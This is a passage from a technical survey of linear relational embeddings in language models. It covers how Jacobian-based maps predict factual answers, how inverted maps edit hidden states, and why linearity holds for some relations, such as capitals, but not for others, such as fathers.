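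Regression can estimate the map when more pairs are available. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) trained affine maps on most of the facts in each of 28 relations, for four models with seven or eight billion parameters. Mean faithfulness on the held-out facts was 0.53 to 0.56, compared with 0.20 for always giving the most common answer, so the maps use the subject.

Trained maps can also succeed where the Jacobian method fails. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) tested both methods on four properties of whole sentences: language, tense, truth, and whether the sentence states a fact or an opinion. They trained a linear probe on thousands of sentences to match the model's answer probabilities. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probe's F1 score for agreement with the model, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.98 for language and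 0.95 for tense. The Jacobian map, which used five examples, came close to the probe only on truth. The map was also slower, taking about 30 minutes for one relation at one layer, whereas the probe took about 40 minutes for all layers. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the two methods used different prompts and very different amounts of data. In two cases, the map's prompts strongly biased the model towards particular answers.

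Low faithfulness shows only that the average slope of the model's own computation, together with the constant, fails to predict the model's answer. The answer may still be in the subject's state, and some other linear map may be able to read it out. A probe has the opposite weakness, since it can find information that the model never uses when it answers.

### Layers, examples and wording

The method also requires choosing the layer at which to read the subject. Hernandez and colleagues chose a layer for each relation in GPT-J, which has 28 layers, and their choices ranged from the raw embeddings to layer 11. They selected the layers where edits made with the map were most successful, which are not always the layers where the map is most faithful. Rohweder and colleagues selected for faithfulness among six candidate layers in OLMo-3-7B, and layer 17, about halfway through the network, was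 best for 15 of 28 relations.

Faithfulness typically rises over the early layers and falls sharply in later ones. For athletes and their sports, the map works on GPT-J from about layer 7 to layer 17, after which faithfulness drops steeply. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that in late layers, information for predicting the next word, such as "plays", may displace information about the athlete in the state at the subject's last token. To test this, they removed the words of the relation, so that each line of the prompt read like "Roger Federer tennis". The next word was then the sport itself, and faithfulness kept rising through the late layers.

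This is weaker support than it looks. In the shortened prompt, the subject's last token is also the prompt's last token, so s and o are states at the same position. As the chosen layer approaches the final one, fewer layers separate them. At the final layer F is the identity, so any sensible linear approximation is exact. In the full prompt, attention has to move the information from the athlete's name to a later position. If it has done so by layer 17, changing the athlete's state afterwards will have little effect on the answer, even if that state still contains the sport.

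Some evidence suggests that this information stays. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) trained linear probes to predict the object's row of the unembedding matrix from the subject's state. In all three models tested, the probes did best about 75% of the way through the network and only slightly worse at the final layer. GPT-J was not one of these models, so the result is not conclusive, but it counts against the idea that late layers erase the facts.

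The other choices matter less. Scores for most relations level off at about five examples. Hernandez and colleagues used eight because that was the most they could fit on one graphics card. Merullo and colleagues found that examples the model gets wrong produce equally good maps, so there is no need to filter them. Rewording the prompt also makes little difference:

| Relation | Wordings tried | Range of faithfulness |
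|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 4 | 0.84–0.87 |
| Athlete to sport | 3 | 0.78–0.81 |
| Person to occupation | 3 | 0.41–0.46 |
| Adjective to superlative | 2 | 0.92–0.93 |

A map computed from prompts with examples gives similar results when applied to a hidden state from a prompt containing only the subject's name, because the map already encodes the relation.

### Why the matrix needs a slope factor

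Without the slope factor β, mean faithfulness on GPT-J is 0.43. It rises to 0.59 at β = 2.25, then falls slowly to 0.52 at β = 5. Hernandez and colleagues use 2.25 for every relation on this model because faithfulness at that value correlates best with the causality score, which measures how often edits based on the map succeed.

W consistently underestimates the change between two subjects, as the four ratios of 2.5 to 4.3 showed, so its errors in slope don't average to zero. If they did, multiplying W by anything other than 1 would make it worse.

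Normalization is one possible cause. Another is a function that levels off near the subjects, such as F(s) = tanh(2s), which is steep around s = 0 and nearly flat at s = −1 and s = 1. If the two subjects are at −1 and 1, the slope at both is 0.141, so the averaged Jacobian is also 0.141, and the averaged constant is 0. But F rises from −0.964 to 0.964 between the subjects, an average slope of 0.964, which the Jacobian underestimates by a factor of 6.8.

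| s | True F(s) | Prediction with β = 1 | Prediction with β = 6.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.964 | −0.141 | −0.964 |
| 0.5 | 0.762 | 0.071 | 0.482 |
| 1 | 0.964 | 0.141 | 0.964 |

The Jacobians at the subjects don't capture the steep stretch between them. Adding more subjects at −1 and 1 would not help, because they would all have the same small slope. Something similar may happen in a language model. If the model gives a high probability to "trumpet" as Miles Davis's instrument, a small change to his hidden state shouldn't alter the answer much, so the computation may be flat around most real subjects and steep in between. The slope factor corrects for this on average, but it cannot make a linear map follow the curve, as the row for 0.5 shows. Because it is a single number, it also cannot correct some directions more than others.

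Rohweder and colleagues explain the slope factor differently. They write the LRE as

LRE(s) = mean of [F(sᵢ) + βJᵢ(s − sᵢ)]

where the mean runs over the example subjects. The first term is the average output for those subjects, and it is the same whichever new subject one asks about. Only the second term depends on s. If β is too small, the first term dominates and the map gives nearly the same answer for everyone. A larger β strengthens the part that distinguishes one subject from another.

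The two explanations are compatible, since a slope that is too small would leave the second term too weak. But they suggest different values of β. If β has to restore the true size of the change, it should match the measured underestimate. If it only has to lift the correct token above the others, any large enough value should work. The results on GPT-J look more like the second case, because the value of 2.25 is below all four measured ratios and more than doubling it lowers faithfulness by only seven points.

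In the original formula, Hernandez and colleagues multiply W by β but leave b unchanged, whereas Rohweder and colleagues also include β in the constant. This made no difference in the tanh example because the subjects were centred on zero. If the curve and its subjects are moved ten units to the right, putting the subjects at 9 and 11, the original formula with β = 6.8 predicts about 7.3 and 9.2. The correct outputs are still −0.964 and 0.964, which Rohweder and colleagues' formula gives. Both formulas get the difference between the two outputs right, but the original also shifts every prediction by the same amount. In a language model, this shift matters only if it changes which token scores highest. The improvement from 0.43 to 0.59 already accounts for any harm the shift does.

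Later studies have tuned β more freely, which makes their scores harder to compare. Merullo and colleagues fit one value per relation to avoid disadvantaging any relation, and Rohweder and colleagues do the same, although they wrongly describe this as the original method. Valer and colleagues found best values from 0.5 to 5 across two models and four relations. Half of the best values were 5, the highest they tried, so the real optimum in those cases may be higher.

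### Word forms and maps without a constant

In 2000, Paccanaro and Hinton trained linear relational embeddings, which multiplied a concept's vector by a matrix without adding a constant. Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, tested whether the averaged Jacobian also works without its constant. They used the Bigger Analogy Test Set, which has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each. Some of these relations are morphological, meaning they connect forms of a word, such as "child" and "children" or "teach" and "teacher". Others concern meanings or general knowledge, such as an animal and its young.

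On GPT-J, they compared Ws alone with the full map, using β = 7 for the full map. β doesn't matter for Ws alone, because the normalization before the unembedding removes the vector's size.

| Relations | Ws | βWs + b |
|---|---|---|
| 14 morphological relations | 90% | 95% |
| Other relations | 40% | 61% |

For word forms, the matrix accounts for nearly all of the map's accuracy. Maps that only add a vector to the subject's state could not reproduce these relations. They did better on relations of meaning and general knowledge, where the constant term also helps the full map most.

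Tests in other languages on Llama-7b, an early open model from Meta, showed a similar contrast. For plurals in German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese, the matrix alone scored 56% and the full map 68%. For the colours of things, the matrix alone scored 19% and the full map 70%, while adding only the constant b to the subject's state scored 45%. This may be because the answer to a colour question is always one of a few words, so a constant can push the output towards colours in general while the matrix determines which one. A plural depends on the word itself, so no single vector could supply it.

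The same reasoning explains why prefixes such as "un-" and "over-" are an exception among word forms. The first token of the answer is often just the prefix, so the 50 answers for "un-" have only seven different first tokens, and those for "over-" have four. Xia and Kalita note that a matrix alone is poorly suited to relations in which many subjects share one answer.

Scoring by first tokens also makes some of the morphological results hard to interpret. When Xia and Kalita looked at the matrix's top predictions, all 42 plurals they counted were full, correct forms, and their examples include irregular ones such as "women". For nouns ending in "-ness", however, only 7 predictions were full, correct forms, while 35 were just the stem. If the correct answer begins with the stem as a separate token, a map that reproduces only the stem counts as faithful even though it hasn't produced the ending.

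## Using a relation's map to read, edit and locate concepts

One can also invert a relation's map to edit the model's answers. If the LRE for *plays the instrument* is accurate, its inverse should give the change to the hidden state for Miles Davis that makes the model answer "guitar" instead of "trumpet". Hernandez and colleagues used such edits as a second test of their maps, because a map could match the model's answers while relying on information that only correlates with them.

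### From a new answer to an edit

GPT-J completes "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet" and "Cat Stevens plays the" with "guitar". Write s and s′ for the two musicians' hidden states, and o and o′ for the final-layer states that predict the two instruments. If one map describes both musicians, then

o = βWs + b

o′ = βWs′ + b

Subtracting the first line from the second removes the constant b, and solving for the difference between the musicians gives

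Δs = s′ − s = (1/β)W⁻¹(o′ − o)

To make the edit, Hernandez and colleagues run the model on the prompt about Davis, add Δs to the chosen layer's output at the last token of the name, and let the remaining layers run as usual. The edit succeeds if the first token of "guitar" becomes the model's top prediction, and the causality score is the share of edits that succeed. They leave out the division by β because they found that edits need to be larger than the formula gives.

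### Why the inverse has to be low-rank

The inverse of W maps each output singular vector back to its paired input vector and divides by the pair's gain, so it applies the largest multipliers to the directions with the least influence on the output. If W is diagonal with gains 2 and 0.01, and the desired change in output is (2, 0), the correct edit is (1, 0). But if the measured difference o′ − o has an error of 0.1 in the second direction, the inverse turns (2, 0.1) into (1, 10), and the resulting error is ten times as large as the correct edit.

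Some error is inevitable. The two final-layer states come from different prompts and may differ in ways unrelated to instruments. W is also an average, so it may not fit either musician exactly.

A low-rank pseudoinverse, W†, avoids this problem by inverting only the pairs with the largest gains. In the example, keeping one pair gives the desired result, (1, 0). But this also discards any real change along the second direction, so the number of pairs matters. On GPT-J, causality rises until the inverse keeps about 256 of the 4,096 pairs, then declines. Faithfulness stays level beyond that point because the small gains hardly affect the output in the forward direction. The best number of pairs for a single relation ranged from 17 for the gender of names to 243 for antonyms.

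Because of the weak directions, many different edits also have nearly the same effect. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) covers the exact case, where the Jacobian sends a vector u to zero and adding any multiple of u to an edit leaves its first-order effect unchanged. The pseudoinverse returns the shortest of these equivalent edits. A successful edit therefore shows that its direction is enough to change the answer, but the actual difference between Davis and Stevens in the model may be quite another vector.

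### How well the edits work

The mean causality score on GPT-J is 0.81, compared with a mean faithfulness of 0.59. Both scores use the layer where edits work best for each relation, and the edits also use the best rank.

| Relation | Rank of inverse | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 68 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Country to currency | 88 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| Food to country | 113 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
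| Musician to instrument | 198 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Task to tool | 145 | 0.29 | 0.76 |
| Company to headquarters | 126 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| Company to CEO | 173 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| Person to father | 217 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| Star to constellation | 152 | 0.41 | 0.27 |

Causality is higher than faithfulness for every listed relation except constellations and comparatives, and for comparatives both are above 0.9. Constellations also stand out in OLMo-7B, a newer model. Merullo and colleagues found that it names the right constellation 84% of the time, but edits succeed only 44% of the time.

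It is not entirely clear what counts as a success in these scores. Hernandez and colleagues define success as the new object being the top prediction. Merullo and colleagues say they use the original score, but they report top predictions separately as "hard causality", which implies that the ordinary score is more lenient.

Hernandez and colleagues compared their edits with replacing Davis's state by Stevens's. The replacement should be the best possible result, since the edit is meant to approximate Stevens's state. For the relations they plotted, the edit's success rate closely followed the replacement's from layer to layer. They also inserted the final-layer state o′, or the row of the unembedding matrix for "guitar", at Davis's position. Neither behaved like the edit, which suggests that the edit does more than write the answer into the subject's position.

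Across relations, faithfulness and causality have a correlation of 0.84 when the layer and rank are chosen for the best edits, and 0.74 when they are chosen for the best predictions. The 0.84 is somewhat inflated because the slope factor was chosen to maximize it. With a slope factor of 1, the correlation is 0.58.

The model still writes fluently after an edit. It continues "Miles Davis plays the" with "guitar live with his band", and "Siri was created by" with "Google" and a remark about Google Maps. It also continues fluently when the edit changes the past tense of "close" from "closed" to "walked". This fits the derivation, in which the edit imitates the effect of changing the subject. But a few fluent examples don't show whether the edit leaves other facts about Davis unchanged.

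Changing a hidden state in one prompt also does not update related facts elsewhere. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) studied this problem in models trained from scratch on synthetic knowledge graphs, which are networks of facts, in this case resembling family trees. Some of these models developed a bilinear structure, in which a relation acts as a matrix between two concept vectors. In those models, editing one fact also changed its reverse and other facts that depended on it, whereas edits to models without the structure led to contradictions. It is unclear how much this applies to models trained on ordinary text.

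### Leakage through attention

Edits stop working at earlier layers than predictions do. For some relations, the map still predicts the model's answer well at a layer where changing the subject's state no longer changes the answer.

Hernandez and colleagues attribute this to leakage through attention. When the edit is made at a deeper layer, the positions of "plays" and "the" may already hold more information about the trumpet, which they pass on despite the edit. Replacing the whole state with Stevens's also stops working at about the same layers, so the problem seems to come from changing one state at one layer rather than from the map.

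### Why an edit can succeed where a prediction fails

Part of the explanation is that errors in the constant b, which can mislead the forward map, cancel in the edit. Editing is also easier in one respect, because the forward map has to compute the instrument from Davis's state, whereas the edit starts from o′, a state in which the model has already computed "guitar".

A third reason is that the model itself completes the computation after an edit. In the earlier example of F(s) = tanh(2s), with subjects at −1 and 1, the slope at both subjects is only 0.141. Based on that slope, moving the output from −0.964 to 0.964 would take an edit of 1.928/0.141, or about 13.6, although the subjects are only 2 apart. The edited state is then at 12.6, far beyond the second subject, but F is flat there and returns 1.000, close to the intended output. The forward prediction from the same slope was far too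 small. Edits that are too long may be similarly harmless in a transformer, which would explain why leaving out β does no harm, but not why the longer edits work better. Leakage is one possible reason, since a stronger edit may be needed to outweigh the information other positions have already picked up.

The prompt helps as well. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, split the first-order effect of an edit v into three factors. Let p be the model's probabilities for the next token, let r be a vector with a 1 for every token that expresses the concept and a 0 for every other token, and let J be the Jacobian from the hidden state to the token scores. The change in the concept's total probability is then approximately

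σₚ(Jv) × σₚ(r) × Corrₚ(r, Jv)

where the standard deviations σ and the correlation run over the vocabulary, weighted by p. The first factor, capacity, measures how much the edit changes the scores at all. The third, alignment, measures whether it raises the right ones. The second, responsiveness, doesn't depend on the edit. If the concept's tokens have total probability q, it equals √(q(1 − q)), which is 0.03 when q is 0.1% and 0.3 when q is 10%. An edit towards "guitar" should therefore work much better after "plays the" than in a text where no instrument is likely to come next.

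Shafran and Geva tested this with 50 concepts in four models of seven to nine billion parameters. Low capacity reduced the effect of an edit by 84%, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. Poor alignment could make an edit suppress the concept it was meant to promote. As long as the text stayed reasonably fluent, about 94.5% of the added probability went to tokens that were already in the top 2.5% of the vocabulary. That is thousands of tokens in a large vocabulary, but the result suggests that edits mostly raise the probability of continuations the prompt already allows. High causality scores for prompts that call for an instrument or a capital may therefore not carry over to freer text.

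### Recomputing the slope during an edit

Using a single inverse treats the slope as constant all the way from one concept to the other. *Activation Flow* (2026) instead moves in small steps and recomputes the Jacobian after each one, which requires many more Jacobian computations. At every point it takes the shortest step that changes the output scores in the desired direction, and it adds the same shift to the hidden states of several examples at once. In the tanh example, such a path starts where the slope is shallow, needs only small changes to s in the steep middle, and stops at s = 1, so the total edit is 2 instead of 13.6.

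Another option is to spread the edit over the layers. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) approximates each layer by its own linear map and uses control theory, the mathematics of steering a system towards a target, to compute an adjustment at every layer. Each adjustment depends on the model's actual state at that layer, so later adjustments can correct errors left by earlier ones. The method changes the state at the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction, so it does not produce an altered version of the subject.

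### Directions for individual concepts

An edit from trumpet to guitar is specific to a pair of objects. Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, use the same inverse to find one direction per concept, such as "located in France". They call this direction a linear relational concept (LRC) and compute it as follows:

1. Estimate W and b from prompts about cities in various countries, using only prompts that the model answers correctly.
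2. For each training prompt whose answer is France, compute W†(o − b), which maps the object's state back to a subject's state.
3. Average the results and scale the average to length 1.

The method assigns a new city to the country whose direction has the largest dot product with the city's hidden state. Before scaling, subtracting England's direction from France's gives W†(o′ − o), where o and o′ are the average object states for England and France. This is the same kind of edit as before.

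The original LRE uses the state that predicts the object's first token, so it cannot distinguish "Bill Gates" from "Bill Clinton". Chanin and colleagues instead average the states over all of the object's tokens and differentiate that average. Their maps also stop before the final layer, going from layer 17 for the subject to layer 21 for the object in Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, and from layer 14 to layer 20 in GPT-J. The pseudoinverse keeps 192 directions in both models.

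They compared these directions with a linear support vector machine (SVM), a standard trained classifier, and with the average hidden state of each object's subjects:

| Method | Llama 2 accuracy | Llama 2 causality | GPT-J accuracy | GPT-J causality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRC | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| LRC, first token and final layer only | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| SVM | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
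| Average state | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.56 |

The advantage in causality was statistically significant in all five random splits of the data for both models. The advantage in accuracy is less robust, since it was significant in every split for Llama 2, but for GPT-J the LRC was significantly better in one split and the SVM in another. Using earlier object states improves accuracy but not causality. It may help Llama 2 more because 28% of its test answers have several tokens, compared with 2% for GPT-J.

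These causality scores are not comparable with the 0.81 from the original edits. Chanin and colleagues change the subject's state at every layer, which prevents the leakage described above. They count an edit as successful if the new object becomes more likely than the old one, even if a third word is more likely than both. They also exclude relations such as countries and capitals, because each object has only one subject and there would be nothing left to test on.

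The low score for average states is surprising, because newer work finds that differences between averages steer models better than trained classifiers do. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared 14 directions ranging from a classifier's to the difference between two averages. The classifier's direction steered weakly because its cosine with that difference was only 0.25 to 0.46. The step size may explain the conflict. Average states for French and English cities share whatever cities have in common, so they may be nearly parallel. After scaling to length 1, two vectors with a cosine of 0.95 differ by a length of 0.32, whereas perpendicular ones differ by 1.41. Chanin and colleagues give only one edit strength per model, and if they used it for every method, the edits from averages would have been much smaller.

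An LRC may steer better than an SVM because W† can only return combinations of input directions to which the output is sensitive. An SVM may use any direction that separates the examples, including ones that have no effect on later layers. Shafran and Geva's results support this explanation. Sensitivity was concentrated in a median of 23 to 47 directions, depending on the model, and restricting trained classifiers to these directions improved steering by 17 to 118% while reducing detection accuracy by 3%. But the sensitive directions changed with the context, so a direction that works in prompts about cities may have less effect in other prompts.

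When Chanin and colleagues estimated the map from a single prompt, accuracy was 0.69 if that prompt's answer was a different object from the concept's, but only 0.31 if it was the same object, which puzzled them. The formula may explain the difference. With one prompt, b = o₁ − Ws₁. If the same prompt also supplies the object's state, o₁ cancels and W†(o₁ − b) = W†Ws₁, which is only the part of that subject's state that W† retains. With a different object, the result also includes W†(o − o₁), the change that leads from one object to the other.

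Even a direction that works well may represent something broader than its label. Christ and colleagues applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation and found that many maps also work for similar relations. They explain this by saying that the maps extract general properties, such as the country associated with something, whether it is a capital city or a dish. They trained their maps directly and did not invert them. If the same holds for maps based on the Jacobian, the direction for "located in France" may be closer to "associated with France".

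### The attribute lens

The forward map can also be used to read hidden states. The logit lens, an older technique, applies the unembedding directly to a hidden state from a middle layer to show which next token the state already makes most likely. Hernandez and colleagues' attribute lens applies an LRE before the unembedding, so it shows what the state contains about one chosen relation. For example, the text "Bill Bradley was a" is about a former basketball player who went to Princeton and became a senator, but it mentions neither sports nor universities. Applying the sports map and the university map to the same hidden states still gives a different answer for each.

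The main test of the lens used prompts meant to make GPT-J state a falsehood. One kind states twice that the capital of England is Oslo, then begins the sentence a third time. The other states it once, with an instruction to repeat it exactly. There were 11,891 prompts of each kind, all about facts that the model gets right without the distraction. The lens read the hidden state at the last mention of the subject, here "England".

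| Type of prompt | Source of ranking | True object first | True object in top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated falsehood | Model's output | 2% | 41% |
| Repeated falsehood | Attribute lens | 54% | 71% |
| Instruction to repeat | Model's output | 3% | 25% |
| Instruction to repeat | Attribute lens | 63% | 78% |

The true answer can usually still be read from the subject's state when the model gives the false one. The rates of 54% and 63% are close to the mean faithfulness of 0.59 on ordinary prompts, although that figure weights the relations differently. This suggests that the bait has little effect on the state at "England" and acts later, perhaps when attention copies "Oslo" from the earlier sentence. The lens shows only that "London" can be read from the state with a map computed on other prompts, not that the model represents "Oslo" as false.

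The attribute lens requires choosing a relation in advance and having examples of it. Rohweder and colleagues remove this requirement with an entity lens, which averages Jacobians over prompts of the form "Spain is known for", using entities of the same type as the one of interest. It leaves out the constant term, and one version also subtracts the other entities' states, so that for Russia it should rank "vodka" or "Kremlin" above "Europe". On OLMo-3-7B, the lens's top five tokens included the correct country for 71% of cities and the correct sport for 36% of athletes, but the correct father for only 1% of people and the correct university for none. The lens finds what an entity is best known for, so retrieving a less prominent fact still requires a map for that relation.

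## Why the linear map works for some relations and fails for others

Rohweder and colleagues report that on OLMo-3-7B, the LRE for capitals agrees with the model for 87.5% of countries, but the LRE for fathers agrees for only 7.5% of people. Missing facts in the model can't explain all such failures, since GPT-J correctly named dozens of CEOs that none of the linear methods Hernandez and colleagues tried could reliably recover.

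One possible reason the linear map fails for fathers and CEOs is that there are too many candidates. Another is that the training text rarely mentions them alongside their subjects. A third is that the subject's hidden state represents them more weakly than other facts. These explanations are hard to separate because easy relations tend to be easy in all three respects. For example, Paris is one of a short list of capitals, often appears next to "France" in text, and is among the best-known things about France.

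### The number of possible answers

Hernandez and colleagues suggested that the names of people and companies form sets too large for the model to encode linearly at a single layer, so it may use a more complicated procedure across several layers.

Relations in which almost every subject has its own answer are a good test of this, because a map can't score well on them by repeating a common answer. The scores below come from Rohweder and colleagues, and the answer counts come from the original dataset.

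| Relation | Distinct answers | Faithfulness on OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Singer to band | 21 | 0.86 |
| Country to largest city | 24 | 0.92 |
| Country to capital | 24 | 0.88 |
| Pokémon to its evolved form | 44 | 0.32 |
| Superhero to archnemesis | 90 | 0.30 |
| Superhero to secret identity | 100 | 0.50 |
| Company to CEO | 287 | 0.05 |
| Person to mother | 962 | 0.07 |
| Person to father | 968 | 0.07 |

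The trend is clear, but a relation can score low with few possible answers or high with many. The dataset has only 23 currencies, and the map for currencies scores 0.40. On GPT-J, the map for superlatives scores 0.93 with 79 different answers, whereas the map from tasks to tools scores 0.29 with 51. There is also no obvious geometric limit at a few hundred answers, since GPT-J's unembedding is itself a matrix and has to distinguish about 50,000 tokens. The relations at the bottom of the table also involve much less famous subjects than countries, so the table can't separate the effect of the number of answers from the effect of fame.

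Rohweder and colleagues tested a related quantity, the average number of subjects per answer. It ranges from 1.0 for capitals to 189 for the continents of landmarks, and its rank correlation with faithfulness is only 0.36, which is not statistically significant over 28 relations. Capitals and fathers both have a value of 1.0, since the quantity measures how often answers repeat and is a poor guide to how many possible answers there are.

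### How often subject and object appear together in training

Merullo and colleagues looked for the explanation in the training data. They searched the roughly two trillion tokens of Dolma, the text used to train the first OLMo models, for about 10,000 names of subjects and objects. They counted one co-occurrence each time both names of a subject-object pair appeared in the same training sequence. They computed LREs for 24 factual relations at eight points in training, from 41 billion tokens to two trillion. They judged the maps mainly by causality, because faithfulness can look high when an early model keeps predicting the same token.

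A relation's average subject-object co-occurrence count correlated with causality at 0.82, more strongly than the counts for subjects alone (0.66) or objects alone (0.59). Causality was consistently high, with a mean of over 0.9, when the average count exceeded about 1,000 for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. The smallest model had the highest threshold, but three models are too few to establish an effect of size. The stage of training made little difference. The map usually worked after only 41 billion tokens if the relation's pairs had already appeared often enough.

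Models are more likely to know frequent facts, so knowledge alone might explain linearity. In OLMo-7B, causality correlates with the model's accuracy at 0.74, but one can be much higher than the other. The model names stars' constellations far more reliably than edits can change its answers, and stars and their constellations co-occur only about 21 times on average. At one point in training, by contrast, edits to foods' countries of origin succeeded 65% of the time, while the model answered only 42% of such questions correctly.

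This link is strong enough that LRE scores can help estimate how often an object appears in the training text. Merullo and colleagues trained a regression on OLMo to make this estimate from the scores of the relation's LRE and the model's accuracy and confidence. When they applied it to GPT-J, its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count for 65% of objects, compared with 42% for a regression without the LRE scores and 31% for always guessing the average. Some errors were enormous, such as an estimate of 974,550 mentions for the constellation Boötes, which had 2,817.

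None of this shows that frequency causes linearity, because testing that would require retraining models on altered data. The correlation also falls to 0.42 for eight commonsense relations. Counting names is a poor measure for these relations because a text can explain what historians do without containing the phrase "researching history".

On OLMo-3-7B, Rohweder and colleagues found a weaker link. Faithfulness had a rank correlation of 0.46 with co-occurrence, 0.57 with object frequency and 0.14 with subject frequency. This doesn't directly contradict the earlier result, because they used faithfulness instead of causality, a different set of relations, and co-occurrence anywhere in a document. The choice of measure matters a lot for some relations, such as currencies on GPT-J, where causality was far higher than faithfulness.

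The frequency effect may also appear within a single relation. Rohweder and colleagues separately tested 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city and for which the model knew both cities. The map for capitals got 12 right, including seven of the nine countries from the original dataset but only five of the 13 they had added, which appear less often in text. Some wrong answers from the capital and largest-city maps were famous cities associated with the country, such as Paris for Ivory Coast and Geneva for Switzerland. Others repeated the country's name.

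### How prominent the answer already is

The explanation that Rohweder and colleagues favour is that an LRE works if the subject's hidden state already makes the answer prominent, before the prompt has asked for it. They test this with their entity lens, since prompts such as "Spain is known for" mention no particular relation. For an entity e with hidden state sₑ, its two versions are:

plain lens = mean of Jᵢsₑ

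contrastive lens = mean of Jᵢ(sₑ − sᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the state of another entity of the same type, such as another country, and Jᵢ is the Jacobian computed on that entity's prompt. The score for a relation takes four steps:

1. Give the model an ordinary prompt for the relation, with eight examples, and record its answer, such as "Paris" for France.
2. Apply the lens to France's state under the neutral prompt, always at layer 17.
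3. Unembed the result and find the rank of "Paris" among all tokens in the vocabulary.
4. Take the median of the logarithm of this rank over all subjects, and reverse its sign so that a higher score means a more prominent answer.

The median rank is about 7 for capitals, about 5,000 for fathers, and over 30,000 for CEOs and currencies. Across the 28 relations, faithfulness has a rank correlation of 0.74 with the contrastive lens's score and 0.77 with the plain lens's score. Rohweder and colleagues conclude that linear decodability is largely a property of the subject's representation, not of the relation. The lens itself contains nothing about capitals or fathers, but the score depends on the relation because it uses the model's answers to the relation's questions.

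The correlation holds under several controls. It is 0.76 after controlling for the number of subjects per answer, and 0.78 after also controlling for how common the answer tokens are. Eleven of the relations are about people, but the result doesn't depend on any one type of subject. Leaving out each type in turn gives values between 0.70 and 0.80.

A check that uses no Jacobian supports the same conclusion. Rohweder and colleagues had the model continue two prompts about each subject, "is best known for" and a request for facts, and searched 90 tokens of each continuation for the correct object. The country appeared for 96% of cities, the capital for 29% of countries, the father for 11% of people and the archnemesis for 6% of superheroes. These rates correlated at 0.57 with how often the lens put the object in its top five. Their rank correlation with faithfulness, calculated from the published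 figures for these 14 relations, is about 0.7. The largest-city relation is an exception, because the city appeared for only 21% of countries but the map's faithfulness is 0.92.

### How robust the entity lens is

The correlation of 0.74 is less reliable than it looks. Tuning each LRE's settings on the test subjects inflates faithfulness, probably most for relations with only 20 or so subjects, where the best of 36 combinations of settings can look good by luck. The lens had no such advantage, since it used the same layer for every relation. The correlation also depends heavily on a few relations. It would have been 0.42 if the false perfect scores for presidents' birth and election years had been left in.

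Results on other models are mixed:

| Model | Contrastive entity lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| GPT-J | 0.43 | 0.47 |

The association is positive in all seven models. But on three of them, the logit lens, which uses no Jacobian, predicts faithfulness at least as well, so the prediction doesn't always depend on the Jacobian. The correlation also varies with the wording of the neutral prompt. On Qwen3 8B, it was only 0.34 with the original wording and between 0.24 and 0.73 with others. Rohweder and colleagues found that hidden states at the start of a text were abnormally large in this model, so they put a line break before the subject, which raised the correlation to 0.66. This change is reasonable, but they made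 it after seeing the low result.

The contrastive version also depends on which entities it subtracts. For a set of French speakers, the token "French" had a median rank of 47 when the comparison people spoke other languages, but 665 when they all spoke French, because the subtraction removed what the two groups had in common. The same change left the rank between 55 and 64 with the plain lens.

Prominence is much worse at predicting individual facts. Within a relation, the median correlation between the ranks that the lens and the LRE give to the same subjects' answers is only 0.24, with a range of −0.40 to 0.66. So the lens predicts fairly well that the map for capitals will work better than the map for fathers, but it is little help in predicting which capitals the map will get right.

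### Maps that extract broad properties

If a map mostly passes on what is already prominent in the subject's state, similar relations should be able to share a matrix. Rohweder and colleagues tested this by splitting each LRE into its constant and the part that depends on the subject, βWs. For example, they kept the constant for capitals but took βWs from the map for largest cities. In another version, they replaced βWs with the output of the plain entity lens, multiplied by β. The table shows how many correct answers each combination gave.

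| Relation | Subjects | Own βWs | βWs from the paired relation | Entity lens | Constant alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 22 | 12 | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| Country to largest city | 22 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Athlete to position | 24 | 19 | 21 | 18 | 7 |
| Athlete to sport | 24 | 22 | 21 | 21 | 6 |

The constant seems to determine which relation the map computes, and the matrix supplies information about the subject that works for more than one relation. With the constant for capitals, even the matrix for largest cities produces capitals. The entity lens is a good substitute when the subjects are athletes but a weaker one when they are countries. The father and mother relations would have been a stricter test, since the answers to both are people's names, but their maps almost never give the right answer.

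Christ and colleagues found this kind of sharing on a larger scale when they swapped maps among 79 relations, many of which they had designed to overlap. The maps for the gender associated with personal characteristics, university degrees and occupations were nearly interchangeable, scoring around 0.65 in any combination. The maps for the inside and outside colours of fruit were also nearly interchangeable, but scored only about 0.3. Relations about countries formed another group. The researchers base their view that the maps extract broad properties on these groups.

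Some of the groups have little to do with meaning. The map for a word's first letter also works for superlatives, probably because "tallest" often begins with the same token as "tall". Another group contains relations in which the map only has to copy part of the subject, such as matching some microchips to their manufacturers. The relations that Christ and colleagues had expected to share the property of age had nothing in common.

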